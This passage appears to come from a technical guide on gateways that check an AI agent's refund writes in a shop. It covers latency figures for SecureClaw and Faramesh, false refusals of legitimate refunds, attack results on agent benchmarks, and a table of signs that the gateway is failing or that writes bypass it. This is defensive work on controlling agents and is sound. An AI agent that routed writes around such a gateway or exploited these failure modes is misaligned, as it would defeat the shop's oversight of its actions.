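SecureClaw's policy check took 15 milliseconds on average, and no more than 32 milliseconds in 95 percent of cases. A version that splits the check between two servers, so that neither has access to the full request, took 149 milliseconds. A single malicious server could still corrupt the decision. Most organizations that run their own gateway probably don't need the two-server version.

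Ma and Schmid compare these times with model calls that take 500 to 2,000 milliseconds. The ordinary check would add about 1 to 3 percent to the time of a call, and the distributed one about 7 to 30 percent. All the components ran on one computer, and most of the timed requests never reached a commit. A real refund would also need time for the network, the executor's checks and the database.

Faramesh took a median of 2.24 milliseconds to encode a request, decide on it and record the decision, and no more than 9.61 milliseconds in 95 percent of cases. The two tests measured different work on different computers, so they do not show that Faramesh is faster in use. The builder should measure from the agent's tool call to the commit, under a realistic load, and report the slowest 5 percent as well as the median. Checks on a whole task can take longer, as in *Cordon*, where they used more than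 a fifth of the running time.

### False refusals and staff time

A false refusal is a legitimate write that the gateway blocks. To estimate how often this happens, the shop can run last month's legitimate refunds through the gateway without enforcing its decisions, using the stored data as it was at the time of each refund. If the gateway refuses none of 300 refunds, the true rate could still be 1.2 percent. Because employees entered those refunds, the shop also needs to test requests from the agent, with a person making the final write.

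A useful message after a refusal can recover some of the lost work. SecureClaw suggests a safe next step, and Ma and Schmid measured the effect on two small samples.

| Sample | Tasks completed without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| 50 ASB cases | 70% | 86% |
| 30 AgentLeak cases | 40% | 67% |

In the AgentLeak sample, suggestions added about one tool call for every three tasks. No attack succeeded in either sample, though zero in 50 is still consistent with a true success rate of 7 percent.

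A suggestion must not reveal private data or propose a write that nobody requested. If a customer has already received 60.00 euros that day, the gateway can suggest that the agent ask the employee whether to wait until tomorrow, but it should not suggest a 40.00 euro refund just because that amount is within the limit.

The SecureClaw benchmarks don't measure staff time, because the main AgentDojo and ASB runs involved no confirmations and the test program supplied them automatically in AgentLeak. The shop should record how long employees spend on confirmations, on refunds that the gateway wrongly refused, and on updating the policy. Reviewing alarms can take up much of that time. The model judge in the earlier base-rate example raised about 109 alarms in 10,000 writes, which would take about 3.6 hours to review at two minutes each.

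### Signs of failure in service

A gateway can pass every test before launch and fail months later, for instance after a migration or a change of staff. Some failures show up in the shop's ordinary records:

| Sign | Possible cause |
|---|---|
| A refund has no matching approval in the gateway's log | An unlisted write path or a faulty executor |
| Digest mismatches increase after an update | The gateway and executor encode requests differently |
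| More approvals expire before use | A slow queue or clocks that disagree |
| Refusals suddenly stop | The gateway has not loaded its rules, or writes are going around it |
| Employees confirm nearly everything within a second or two | Nobody is reading the screen |
| Employees enter more refunds by hand | Too many false refusals |
| Employees reverse more refunds | The gateway is approving permitted but wrong writes |

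None of these signs is proof by itself. For example, refusals may stop because the agent has improved. The shop can get stronger evidence by sending the executor altered, expired and reused approvals for a dummy order every day. If the executor accepts one, all writes should stop until someone finds the cause.

The daily tests cannot detect permitted refunds on the wrong order. To find them, someone outside the refunds team can compare a random sample of committed refunds with the employees' original instructions. If a sample of 100 refunds contains no mistakes, the true error rate could still be 3.6 percent, so the shop should combine the results from several months.
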